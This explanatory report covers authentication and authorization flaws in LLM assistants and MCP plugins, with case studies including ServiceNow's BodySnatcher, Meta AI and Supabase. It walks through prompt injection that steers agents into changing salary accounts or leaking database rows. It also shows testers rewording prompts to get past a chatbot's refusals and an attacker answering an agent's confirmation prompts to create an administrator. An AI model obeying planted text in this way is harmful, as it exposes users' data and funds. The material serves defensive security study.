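# Authentication bypass and authorization bypass in LLM-based assistants and their plugins

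## Authentication, authorization and the path of a request through an assistant

In an authentication bypass, an attacker gets past the identity check, or the software accepts the attacker as somebody else. In an authorization bypass, a person or program performs an action or reads data that its permissions do not allow. Web developers have dealt with both for decades. They have become a concern for assistants built on large language models because these assistants often look up records, send messages and start jobs in other systems, often for many users. The assistants reach those systems through plugins, which are add-ons that let a program use another service or function. Somewhere along the way, code has to establish who made the request and whether that person has a right to the result.

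### The two checks and how they fail

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", often as a precondition for access. It defines authorization in several senses, and this report uses "verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity". Authentication therefore establishes the identity of the caller, the person or program on whose behalf a request is made, and authorization decides whether that caller may perform the requested action on a given object.

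The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, sorts the underlying flaws by type. (A sister catalogue, CVE, numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products.) *CWE-287*, "improper authentication", covers software that fails to verify a caller's claimed identity, or verifies it too weakly. This includes critical functions with no identity check and checks that an attacker can fool with forged or replayed login data.

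MITRE's *CWE-862*, "missing authorization", describes software that never checks whether a caller has the rights a request needs. *CWE-863*, "incorrect authorization", describes software that makes this check but gets it wrong. MITRE's example is a medical records program that takes the user's role from a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends and the user can edit. *CWE-639* covers a narrower form of the same mistake, in which a user reaches someone else's record by changing the identifier in the request. In MITRE's example, a page lists only the user's own invoices, but the code behind it returns any invoice whose number the user supplies. The attacker in such a case is probably a properly logged-in user.

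### Tokens, OAuth and MCP

After login, the caller's program usually presents an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of granted access, instead of sending a password with every request. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms calls a login statement "bearer" if anyone who holds it can present it alone as proof of identity. The access tokens that assistants use mostly work the same way, so possession is enough to use them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server.

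OAuth is the standard that lets a user give a program access to their account at another service without sharing the password. It involves the user, the program requesting access (the client), the service that holds the data (the resource server) and an authorization server, which issues tokens. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user logs in and approves the access, and the client then receives a token to attach to its requests. A token usually carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of action, such as reading files but not changing them. Scopes are coarse, so a "read payslips" scope does not specify whose payslips the client may read. Operators of assistants also use OAuth for account linking, which ties a user's identity on one system to an account on another.

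Early assistant plugins came in several formats. *LLM07*, an entry in a 2023–24 list of risks from the software security nonprofit OWASP, described them as extensions that the model calls automatically during a conversation, without the application controlling their execution. Much of this work has since moved to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026, the project's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

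*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of an MCP system. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a desktop assistant. An MCP client runs inside the host and handles connections to MCP servers. An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. Each tool is a single function, such as "start a build" or "read a record". A local server runs on the user's device, inside the same trust boundary as the host. A remote server runs on a network and needs the same protection as any web application.

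The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no mandatory authentication for remote servers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its origins as a tool for local use. A March 2025 revision added OAuth. MITRE's entries on authorization note that weaknesses may arise when developers move a single-user application to a multi-user setting, and the protocol's history closely fits that description. Authorization is still optional in the current text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Remote servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules, while local servers take their credentials from settings on the machine.

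### What passes from hop to hop

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes how a single question to an assistant can involve a user, a host, several MCP clients and servers, several authorization servers, and the databases or online services behind them. Tabata adds that none of the resulting trust problems is new to OAuth, though MCP brings more of them together. The table follows one request through the simplest remote arrangement, with one plugin and one outside service.

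| Hop | What the receiver has to go on about the user | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | An account, after login | Password or company sign-on, then a session secret |
| Assistant to model | The text of the conversation, sometimes with a name that the host has added | None |
| Model back to assistant | The name of a tool and the arguments for it | None |
| Assistant to plugin (MCP server) | The account to which the token belongs | An access token for this server |
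| Plugin to outside service | Either the user's account or only the plugin's own | A separate token, or a fixed key |

The two rows without a credential set an assistant apart from an ordinary web application. A model receives and produces text. If the host writes "the user is Alice" into the model's instructions, and a user later types "I am Bob", both statements reach the model as text, and neither proves who the user is. The evidence of identity stays in the host's login session, and the host has to attach it again when it turns the model's output into a request to a plugin.

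On the next hop, the rules require the client to send the token with every request and the server to check that the authorization server issued it for this server and no other. The server returns code 401 when the token is missing, invalid or expired, and 403 when the token is valid but lacks the necessary permissions. Web standards confusingly label 401 "Unauthorized", although it signals an authentication failure. A server that skips these checks has little other protection. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that an MCP server is a web interface that accepts requests from any program able to send them, so an attacker can bypass the assistant and call the server directly. An instruction to the model not to reveal other people's records has no effect on such a call.

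The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now carries its own description, including the name of the client software, which identifies a program, not a person. A server that needs to keep track of something between calls can issue a handle, a reference string that the model passes back as an argument. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than hidden session state, but the caller can alter the handle. PortSwigger's list of flaws specific to the protocol includes servers that accept a session identifier as proof of the user's identity, and a developer could make the same mistake with handles.

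The last hop, from the plugin to the outside service, varies the most. A plugin that uses OAuth for this hop needs a separate token from the service's own authorization server, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules forbid it to pass on the token it received from the client. Many plugins use simpler credentials. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, the blogger peteski22 (2025) looked at the setup instructions for official MCP servers and found a service account token for Grafana (monitoring dashboards), a personal access token for GitHub (code hosting) and a secret key for Stripe (payments). Such credentials can be adequate when each installation has one user. When several people share the plugin, every request reaches the outside service under the same account, and only the plugin can tell the users apart. Security researchers call the plugin a confused deputy if it then uses its own authority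 for a caller who lacks it.

### Four requests to a payroll assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff a payroll assistant. The assistant's MCP server has one tool that fetches a payslip, given an employee number and a month, and another that changes the bank account that receives an employee's salary. The server uses a single key to the payroll system, which gives it access to every record. Company rules let two employees, Alice and Bob, each see and change only their own data.

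Alice logs in and asks for her March payslip. The model produces a call to the first tool with Alice's employee number in it, and the host attaches Alice's token. The server confirms that the token is genuine, current and meant for this server, finds the employee number that belongs to it, and compares that with the number in the call. They match, so the server fetches the payslip. The server uses the number in the call only to identify the requested record, and decides whether Alice may have it based on the number from her token, which the model has no part in writing.

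Suppose the developer left out the token check and let the tool take the employee's name from the conversation. A stranger opens the assistant and claims to be Bob, and the server handles the request as Bob's. The permission check correctly finds that Bob may read Bob's payslip, so the stranger receives it. This is an authentication failure of the kind MITRE calls improper authentication. A thief who presents Bob's stolen token also gets the payslip, even though the server checks the token properly, because the token is valid no matter who presents it.

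In the third request, the token check is back in place and Alice logs in as herself, but she asks for the payslip that goes with Bob's employee number. The server establishes that the caller is Alice, a current employee, but authorization fails because it returns Bob's payslip. If the server has no permission check, MITRE calls the flaw missing authorization. If the check only tests whether the caller is an employee, the flaw is incorrect authorization, more specifically access through a user-controlled identifier. MITRE gives a very similar example of a message board that verifies the user's password and then displays any private message whose number the user enters. Role-based rules do not help much, since Alice and Bob have the same role.

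With an assistant, this third case can occur even when Alice is not an attacker. If the company employs two Bobs, or if the model produces a wrong number, an honest employee can receive a colleague's payslip by accident. The same gap can also give users higher privileges. PortSwigger describes servers that hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. On such a server, an administrator's tool missing from Alice's list would still run if her software called it by name.

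In the fourth request, Alice asks the assistant to summarize a letter from outside the company. An attacker has planted text in the letter that tells the model to change the account her salary is paid into. The model produces the call and the host attaches Alice's token. The request passes both authentication and authorization, because the token is valid and Alice may change her own bank details. Her next salary goes to the attacker, even though she never wanted the change. This attack is called prompt injection. An attacker places text in material that a model processes, and the text steers what the model does.

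Cross-site request forgery is an older web security problem with a similar structure. In the example in NIST's glossary, a customer who is logged in to a bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorizes a large transfer. Here too, the bank identifies the customer correctly, and the customer is authorized to move the money.

Prompt injection can be hard to separate from the two bypasses in practice. One test is whether the server would have been right to carry out the same command if Alice had typed it herself. If so, the fault lies in how the model handled the letter. If the planted text had led the model to fetch Bob's payslip and the server had delivered it, that would also be an authorization bypass, reached through prompt injection. OWASP draws the distinction less sharply. Its list of plugin flaws includes a plugin that treats everything from the model as the user's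 own words and acts without further authorization. In one of its attack scenarios, planted text exploits a code-management plugin with weak access control to transfer a repository and lock the owner out. OWASP recommends that users confirm any action by a sensitive plugin. By that standard, a payroll server that changes bank details without asking Alice is missing a confirmation step.

That is a fair criticism of the design, but the faults are worth separating because they need different fixes. Zhou and colleagues treat prompt injection as a model-level threat, and study attackers who target the login and the tokens by sending web requests straight to a server. Making the model perfectly resistant to planted text would not stop those attackers, and a stricter token check would not have protected Alice's salary.

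### Why a false identity usually defeats both checks

MITRE defines authorization as a decision about what a user can access "assuming a user with a given identity". If that assumption is false, even a correct permission check can grant access to the wrong person. In one of MITRE's examples, a program records a login in two cookies, one that marks the visitor as logged in and one that holds the username. An attacker who sets both by hand skips the password and, by choosing the administrator's username, gains the administrator's powers. The same entry describes a real attack from January 2009, when Twitter did not limit login attempts. The attacker guessed a support team member's password and used that person's administrator panel to get into 33 accounts belonging to celebrities and politicians.

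So an attacker who passes for Bob on the payroll server can read Bob's payslips and redirect his salary, and one who passes for an administrator can do much more. The damage may be limited if the false identity has few rights, or if the service requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action such as a change of bank details. An attacker who passes for Bob only at the assistant may also be unable to access the outside service, if it requires a token that only the real Bob can obtain.

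An authorization bypass does not change the caller's identity. In the third request, Alice was identified as herself throughout. She got one payslip through a tool with an inadequate check, but this did not let her act as Bob in the company's mail system, or even through the payroll server's other tool if that one has a proper check. Sometimes, though, the leaked data is itself a credential. MITRE's observed cases of missing authorization include a chatbot plugin for WordPress, the website software, that let callers retrieve an API key, a fixed secret that a service uses to recognize a program. Anyone who holds such a key can use it to impersonate its owner.

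Whether a failure is one of authentication or authorization does not determine how serious it is. Impersonating Bob exposes Bob's data, but a payslip tool with no permission check, on a server whose key gives access to every record, exposes the whole staff to any employee who works through the employee numbers. The two failures also leave different traces in the logs. A log of the second request would show Bob reading his own payslip, which looks normal, while a log of the third would show Alice reading Bob's, provided that the server recorded both the caller and the record.

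## Why plugins inherit the problem of knowing who is asking

A plugin with one key to every payroll record has to establish whose rights apply to each call. Operating systems had this problem long before language models existed. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and because the statistics file was in SYSX, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to files there. The billing file was in the same directory. One user learned its name and told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission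 to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and Tymshare. The compiler needed the user's authority to write the debugging file and the authority Tymshare had given it to write the statistics file, but it had no way to specify which one a given write relied on. The operating system therefore allowed a write that the user had no right to make.

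The obvious fixes did not work. The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. It also could not block the billing file by name, because there were other sensitive files and someone would have had to edit the compiler for each new one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

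Hardy also pointed out that the code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. A plugin's unchanged code can become wrong in the same way if an administrator replaces a personal key with one that covers the whole company.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

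### The overlap rule

A plugin that holds its own credentials has a similar problem to the compiler, but is worse off in one respect. The compiler ran with the user's authority as well as its own. When a payroll plugin uses a single company key, the request does not include Alice's rights, so the plugin has to enforce them itself.

The rule is easy to state in symbols. Let P(u) be the set of actions that user u may perform, where each action is an operation on a particular object, such as reading record 17. Let S be the set of actions that the plugin's account may perform at the outside service. A sound plugin allows user u only the overlap of the two sets:

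P(u) ∩ S

A plugin that checks only its own account's permissions lets every user do anything that account can do, including any actions the user has no right to perform.

Suppose a plugin's account can read 1,000 records and Alice may read 40 of them. A sound plugin gives her access to only those 40, but an unsound one gives her access to all 1,000, exposing 960 records she may not read. For a stranger with no rights, all 1,000 are exposed. For an administrator who may read everything, nothing is exposed, so a developer who tests the plugin from an administrator's account will see nothing wrong.

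Limiting the plugin's account to what its users need can still leave each user with access to other users' records. If 25 employees may each read a different 40 records, the account needs access to all 1,000, which exposes 960 records to each employee beyond those they may read. Removing any record from the account's access would also take it away from the one employee entitled to it. The excess remains until the plugin checks each user's permissions or uses a separate credential for each user. Limiting the account does help with actions that nobody needs, such as deleting records.

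The rule also depends on a correct value for u, so a false identity defeats it like any other permission check.

### How plugins lose track of the caller

On an Android phone, the operating system checks permissions whenever an app tries to use the camera or the location, however the app's developer wrote the code. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that MCP servers have no such shared layer, so each developer has to design the checks. They describe three patterns:

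| Pattern | What the server does | What a new caller can do |
|---|---|---|
| No authorization | Runs every call it receives | Everything the server can do |
| Cached authorization | Obtains authorization once, then reuses it for later calls | Everything the server can do, once somebody has authorized it |
| Caller-bound authorization | Ties authorization to the caller and asks again when a different one appears | Only what that caller has authorization for |

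Huang and colleagues use the term "caller identity confusion" for a vulnerability in which a server carries out a call under an authorization that it has not tied to the caller. A casual test can easily miss this flaw when the server caches authorization, because the call fails before anyone has logged in. After one legitimate login, the same call succeeds for everybody.

In this account, an attacker only needs to reach a server that a legitimate user has already authorized and send it a tool call, without stealing a credential or taking over the server. Huang and colleagues describe a hypothetical MCP server built by Google, to which Facebook grants access on the assumption that only Google's agents will call it. If the server does not check who is calling, any agent that can reach it over the network can use the access Facebook granted. A server that outsiders cannot reach is much safer,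 although several agents and scripts on one machine may still share it.

Shared service accounts are the simplest cause of this confusion. Huang and colleagues found MCP servers for the chat service Slack and for Amazon's cloud billing data that log in once at startup with a powerful credential and use it for every call. Slack receives a valid credential each time, so it cannot distinguish an attacker's request from a colleague's. This also makes the misuse hard to trace.

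Developers have practical reasons to reuse authorization. Huang and colleagues argue that a server cannot rely on the model to store or forward the user's identity, because the model often runs at another company and may keep no record between requests. Asking the user to log in again for every tool call would make an assistant much less useful. Many servers therefore ask the user to log in once and store the authorization.

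Stored consent can fail in the same way. Some MCP servers act as proxies that pass OAuth logins on to a third-party service. A proxy may use one fixed client ID, which identifies a program to the third party, for all the client programs behind it. Once Alice has approved that ID, the third party may set a cookie in her browser and skip the consent page next time. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious client can register with the proxy and use Alice's earlier approval of another program to obtain an authorization code, a short-lived string that a client exchanges for a token, without her proper consent. The protocol requires such proxies to ask for her consent for each newly registered client before they forward the login.

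In Huang and colleagues' work, "caller" usually means an agent or another program, and their sample fix compares the client program's name with a stored one. That would keep out a stranger's agent, but it would not distinguish Alice from Bob if both use the company's assistant, because the client program is the same.

A token may also reach a service other than its audience, which is the service it was issued for. Suppose the payroll plugin checks only that a token is genuine, so it accepts Alice's token for a calendar plugin. Whoever runs the calendar plugin can then use her token to read her payslips. The June 2025 authorization rules from Model Context Protocol (2025) describe a further problem when a plugin forwards such a token to an outside service. The service may treat the token as though it came from the plugin, or as though the plugin had already checked it. Both systems then rely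 on the token having been checked, when perhaps neither has checked it.

Identifiers that the model fills in recreate Hardy's problem with file names. The user gave the compiler a name that carried no information about the user's right to the file. An employee number in a tool call is much the same. OWASP's 2023 entry on insecure plugin design describes plugins that accept much more than a number. Some let the model write part of the database query, including the filter that selects which rows are returned. Another plugin retrieves embeddings, which are numerical representations of documents, and accepts the database's connection details as free text. An attacker can change the names or host addresses to extract embeddings from databases that should be off limits.

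Malicious input can also reach a plugin through another plugin. OWASP attributes much of the harm from malicious input to weak access control and "the failure to track authorization across plugins". A plugin may blindly trust other plugins and assume that their input came from the user. If a mail plugin had supplied the planted letter in the payroll example, the resulting call to the payroll plugin would have contained no sign that a stranger was behind it. OWASP also lists plugins that authenticate the user without requiring explicit authorization for the particular plugin, so logging in to the assistant gives access to every plugin connected to it.

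### A database leak without escalated privileges

A demonstration from July 2025 shows how far data can leak while every account stays within its permissions. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario, which researchers at General Analysis devised. A developer has connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, to the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The developer uses Cursor to list the latest support tickets, and a customer has planted instructions in one of them.

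Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the permissions of three roles with access to the database. The customer used a public support form whose role could only create that customer's own ticket and messages. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. Cursor connected with the service_role key, which by design skips row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows each role can see or change.

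Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes an attack in which planted text directed the assistant to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. The service role had permission to read the tables and change the field, and the customer's database role gained no rights.

Pomerium, which sells access-control software, calls this "the classic confused-deputy problem". Supabase describes it as stored prompt injection. Willison emphasizes the combination of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and notes that a single MCP server supplied all three.

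The overlap rule shows why the label is hard to settle. If u is the developer, P(u) covers the whole database and the request passes, but if u is the customer, P(u) covers one ticket and the request should fail. The developer was allowed to run the same query, so the database applied the developer's permissions correctly, and prompt injection is the more exact description. But on the customer's side, the effect was the one Hardy described, because someone without access to a file got a more powerful program to use it for them.

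One could tighten the rule so that a request may do only what everyone who influenced it is allowed to do. With d for the developer and c for the customer, the limit becomes P(d) ∩ P(c) ∩ S. In theoretical work in this direction, *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and relates this to information flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted data. The stricter limit would have stopped the leak, but it would also have made the assistant nearly useless for support work, because after reading a customer's ticket it could do nothing that the customer could not do.

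### Five versions of the protocol's rules

MCP's authorization rules changed four times in under two years. The table compares the versions on three points.

| Version | Is authorization required? | Must a server that uses it check a token's audience? | How can an unfamiliar client identify itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| March 2025 | Optional | No explicit rule | Dynamic registration recommended |
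| June 2025 | Optional | Yes | Dynamic registration recommended |
| November 2025 | Optional | Yes | Metadata document recommended, dynamic registration allowed |
| July 2026 | Optional | Yes | Metadata document recommended, dynamic registration deprecated |

The original text of Model Context Protocol (2024) described authentication and authorization as "not currently part of the core MCP specification", but clients and servers could agree on their own schemes.

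The March 2025 rules from Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced OAuth and required every client to use PKCE, a protection against stolen authorization codes. The client generates a one-time secret and sends only a value derived from it when the login begins. It must present the secret itself to exchange the code for a token, so a thief who has only the code cannot obtain a token. The rules let an MCP server also act as the authorization server and issue its own tokens. They required servers to validate tokens, but did not explicitly require a check that each token was meant for the server receiving it.

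The June 2025 revision closed that gap. It reclassified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to name the server each token is for, with the stated purpose of preventing malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protection is strongest when the authorization server can bind a token to the named server, which not all of them can do.

By November 2025, the main concern was how to identify client programs. An authorization server needs to recognize the program asking for access, but an assistant may connect to servers its makers have never heard of. Dynamic client registration lets a program register itself when it connects. The newer alternative, the Client ID Metadata Document, is a file that the client's maker publishes at a web address. It lists the client's name and the addresses where an authorization server may send login results.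 Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, trust comes from the client's domain instead of prior registration. The protocol's November rules recommended metadata documents and reduced dynamic registration to an option.

This improves the identification of software but does not identify the person using it. It also has a gap for local programs. The July 2026 security text from Model Context Protocol warns that the documents cannot by themselves prevent impersonation when a client receives its login results at an address on the user's own machine.

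Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several further precautions in the July 2026 revision. If a login response names the authorization server that issued it, the client must check that name against the one it expected. A client must not use credentials from one authorization server at another. Dynamic registration is now deprecated but will not be removed for at least twelve months. The Agentic AI Foundation says these changes make a system less likely to accept login material from a different trust context.

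The same revision removed the handshake that used to open a connection. The defence Huang and colleagues had published four months earlier relied on that handshake to tie the token, the client and the connection together in one session. Developers now have to make that link from the token that arrives with each request. This could make them less likely to trust a whole session after one check, although a server can still keep a powerful key of its own and use it for every user.

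### Implementers or defaults

Huang and colleagues write that caller identity confusion "does not reflect a flaw in the MCP specification itself" and hold MCP server developers responsible. But they concede that the specification lets servers store and reuse authorization without defining whose requests it should cover.

Zhou and colleagues, writing in May 2026, put more of the blame on the specification. They argue that its rapid changes, combined with fast deployment, made the flaws worse. In their view, many developers built only as much of the login process as they needed to connect, and left out important security checks. Dynamic registration was convenient and already available in existing OAuth software, so developers often used it without restrictions. They want the specification's recommendations on PKCE enforcement and registered addresses to become requirements.

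Some of these criticisms do not match the text. Zhou and colleagues describe metadata documents as merely optional, but the November 2025 rules already recommended them. PKCE had been compulsory for clients since March 2025. Their stronger point is that PKCE's protection depends on the authorization server refusing logins without it, because an attacker has no reason to use a client that follows the rules. The July 2026 text details the client's duties but covers the authorization server's mainly through a general requirement to implement OAuth 2.1.

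The rule on return addresses has a similar weakness. Authorization servers must send login results only to an address that exactly matches a registered one, but this does not help if an attacker can register a malicious address. Deprecating dynamic registration should reduce the problem over time, though existing servers may still offer it.

Implementers are also less to blame if they followed the instructions for local servers. A developer who takes credentials from the machine's settings, as instructed, will often end up using the same stored credential for every call. If somebody later makes the server available to a team, the whole team shares that credential as a service account.

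Stricter defaults would probably help most with authentication. A future version of the Model Context Protocol could make authorization compulsory for remote servers, which would then have to establish whose token they had received. It could not supply P(u), the list of records that a user such as Alice may read, because only the company and its payroll system have that list. The protocol's rules already require servers to "take all necessary steps to ensure no data is returned to unauthorized parties", but each developer has to work out what those steps are.

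## Case reports: assistants that accepted a false identity or served the wrong user

The payroll assistant is invented, but researchers and companies have described real products with the same faults. The fullest account of an assistant accepting a false identity concerns ServiceNow, whose software large organizations use to run help desks, staff requests and other internal work. In four other cases, mainly failures of authorization, a caller could obtain somebody else's data. These cases involve Meta, the project-management company Asana, a hiring chatbot for McDonald's restaurants, and a chatbot whose owner the testers do not name.

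### ServiceNow accepted an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what a user wants from a message and then starts a "topic", a fixed workflow for a task such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. Employees can also use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* describes how Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company, used that outside connection to take full control of a ServiceNow system. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-12420, and AppOmni calls it BodySnatcher.

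When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to identify both the program that delivers it and the person who wrote it. Each connection has a record, called a provider, with the settings for both checks. The program can identify itself with a fixed secret, which works like a password for the whole connection. ServiceNow can identify the person through automatic account linking, in which a script matches the outside user to a ServiceNow account. The rest of the conversation then runs under that account.

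Both checks were too weak in a group of providers that ServiceNow added with its Now Assist AI Agents application. ServiceNow shipped these providers with the same unchanging secret in every customer's system, so anyone who learned it could contact Virtual Agent at any customer where the providers were active. The secret alone gave no special rights, because ServiceNow still treated the sender as an unknown outsider. But account linking required only the secret and an email address. If the address belonged to an existing user, ServiceNow linked the sender to that user's account.

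An attacker who knew an employee's work email address, which is rarely secret, could therefore impersonate that employee, even an administrator. Many companies protect accounts with single sign-on (one company login for many services) and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), but the linking step required neither.

The attacker is in much the same position as the stranger who opens the payroll assistant and claims to be Bob. The payroll server checked no credential, while ServiceNow checked a secret that identified a program rather than a person. Because every customer had the same secret, it did not reliably identify the program either.

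### How an AI agent made the impersonation useful

Costello judged the risk from the impersonation alone to be "relatively minimal". The attacker could write as any user, but the best attack available at that stage was to make the chatbot pass a human support worker a message that appeared to come from an administrator. The message might ask the worker to create an account for a contractor. This had limited value because ServiceNow sent the replies to a preset address outside the attacker's control, so the attacker could not read them.

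The impersonation became far more dangerous when Costello found a way to reach ServiceNow's AI agents, which use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools. ServiceNow had built the new providers for the agent-to-agent protocol, a standard for passing tasks between AI agents. The official interface for these tasks required a ServiceNow login, but Costello read its code and found that it only converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and added it to Virtual Agent's queue. An attacker could write a request in that format and send it through the chatbot's interface, which required only the shared secret and an email address.

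The request had to name an internal topic that starts AI agents. Customers cannot open this topic in ServiceNow's usual design tool, and Costello had to infer some of its steps from the surrounding code. Any active agent would run if the calling user had the necessary permissions, even if no one had deployed it. According to AppOmni, people had generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only on a channel where someone had enabled it.

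One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped with the application could create a record in any table. User accounts and role assignments are records, so this agent could create a new user and make that user an administrator. The agent and the administrator role had the same identifiers in every customer's system, so an attacker who had studied one system knew them for all the others. Costello asked the agent to create the user and assign the role in a single request, because assigning the role required the new account's identifier and the agent's replies did not go to Costello. Costello then set the account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in as an administrator.

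The agent asked for confirmation before each step. The attacker could not see these questions but could guess when they would come, so Costello waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. OWASP advises that users confirm sensitive actions. This would protect Alice from the planted letter, because she would see the question and could refuse. But it gives no protection when the software accepts the answer from the impostor who made the request. A question sent to the real administrator's phone would probably have stopped the attack.

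ServiceNow's permission check seems to have worked as intended. The attacker supplied the email address of an administrator who had the right to create users, so the software applied the overlap rule's P(u) correctly, but to the wrong u. The agent let the impostor do more than Virtual Agent's ordinary topics would have allowed. Those topics can only follow paths that a developer has laid out, while an agent that can write to any table can do much of what an administrator can do.

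### The repair and the official record

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow fixed it and emailed its customers on October 30. The fix replaced the shared secret and removed the agent that Costello had used. The Hacker News reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and provided patches to partners and self-hosting customers. The public catalogue entry appeared on January 12, 2026, 74 days after the fix.

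In that entry, MITRE (2026) lists a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. An attacker needs no account and no action by the victim, and can automate the attack. The score applies to the whole chain of steps, so it does not contradict Costello's low estimate of the impersonation alone.

The catalogue entry, which ServiceNow supplied, classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the agent's excessive privileges better than the login flaw. But the entry's summary describes an unauthenticated user impersonating another user, which fits MITRE's definition of improper authentication. Searching the catalogue for that category to count authentication flaws would miss this case.

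AppOmni argues that ServiceNow fixed one instance of a wider problem, because customers may have built similar providers or equally powerful agents themselves. It recommends requiring multi-factor authentication whenever ServiceNow links an outside user to an account, which would have stopped Costello at the impersonation step. This requires both changing the setting and making sure the linking script contains the code that performs the check. AppOmni also advises customers to review agents before deployment and switch off unused ones.

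Costello doubts that mandatory single sign-on would have been an adequate defence. It might have kept the attacker from logging in with the new account, but the attacker could have told the agent to enable direct logins or to create an interface that needed no login. Costello argues this but did not demonstrate it.

AppOmni calls the flaw "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". It sells a security product for ServiceNow's agents, so it has an interest in that ranking. It says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the two applications involved, but does not say how many had the vulnerable providers active. The demonstration is strong evidence, since it began without an account and ended with an administrator's login.

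### Record numbers that the server did not check

An assistant can identify a caller correctly and still return the wrong person's data. *As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, by the security testing company Praetorian, describes a test of a chatbot it calls InternalAssistant, which answered questions from logged-in users. The testers noticed that requests to the chatbot contained an account number and that the numbers ran in sequence. They changed the number and asked for a summary of "our" previous conversations, trying every number from 1 to 57 five times each. The chatbot returned summaries of many other users' conversations, some with names and other personal information.

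The testers repeated each request because a language model's answers vary. A model may refuse a request and then answer it a minute later, so a single refusal does not show that the data is safe. An ordinary web page usually returns the same record each time, so one request can show whether a permission check is missing. A model can also make up a plausible summary. Praetorian does not say whether it compared the summaries with the stored conversations, but the names and the repeated results make it unlikely that the model invented them all.

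To prevent disclosure, the chatbot's developers had added a filter that scanned incoming messages for attacks, and had instructed the model to refuse certain requests and protect sensitive information. The chatbot declined direct requests for conversation history, but when the testers asked it to analyze the user's questions and quote from them, it returned detailed summaries for every account number in the test.

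Stronger guardrails would not have fixed the flaw, because they checked the wording of a message and the account number was in a separate field. A request to summarize "our" conversations is harmless if the history belongs to the person asking, but the wording doesn't show whether it does. Guardrails could reliably stop the attack only by refusing all such requests, including legitimate ones, which a permission check like the payroll server's would allow.

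Praetorian concludes that prompt injection testing could have revealed the flaw only if the testers also examined how the application connected to the model. That seems right, because a test of the model alone changes the wording but not the account number. The rewording still mattered, because a tester who changed the number and asked only direct questions might have seen only refusals and concluded that the data was safe.

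Meta AI, Meta's public assistant, had a similar flaw. The assistant can generate an image from a written prompt and then edit it. Sandeep (2025), in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts*, explains that an edit request contained a number identifying the set of images to change. When Sandeep replaced it with the number for another user's images, Meta's server returned those images and the prompt used to generate them. The flaw did not depend on the model's answers, because the server required a login but did not check who owned the images.

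Sandeep reported this on December 26, 2024. Meta installed a temporary fix on January 24, 2025, and a full one by April 24. AppSecure, the security company Sandeep founded, reports that Meta paid $10,000 for the discovery and another $4,550 for related issues found in the same investigation.

It is harder to tell how many people an attacker could have reached. Sandeep writes that attackers could find the numbers in shared links or guess them because the format was predictable. The number in the published example has fifteen digits, and Sandeep does not report how many guesses it took to find a valid one. Praetorian's testers, by contrast, could count up from 1. AppSecure's press release describes the exposed data broadly, as private AI interactions, but the demonstration covered prompts for images and the resulting media. Meta's reply to Sandeep describes the data in terms similar to the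 demonstration's.

Long random identifiers would have made both flaws harder to exploit, but would not have replaced the missing permission check. Identifiers leak through shared links, logs and browser histories, and only a permission check can stop someone who has another user's identifier.

### Asana's server and other organizations' projects

Of the five cases, only Asana's involves an MCP server. Asana released the server on May 1, 2025, to let customers use their project data through an assistant. On June 4, the company found a bug that could show users data from other organizations, and took the server offline the same day. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, the bug appears to have been present since the release, which would mean it lasted about five weeks.

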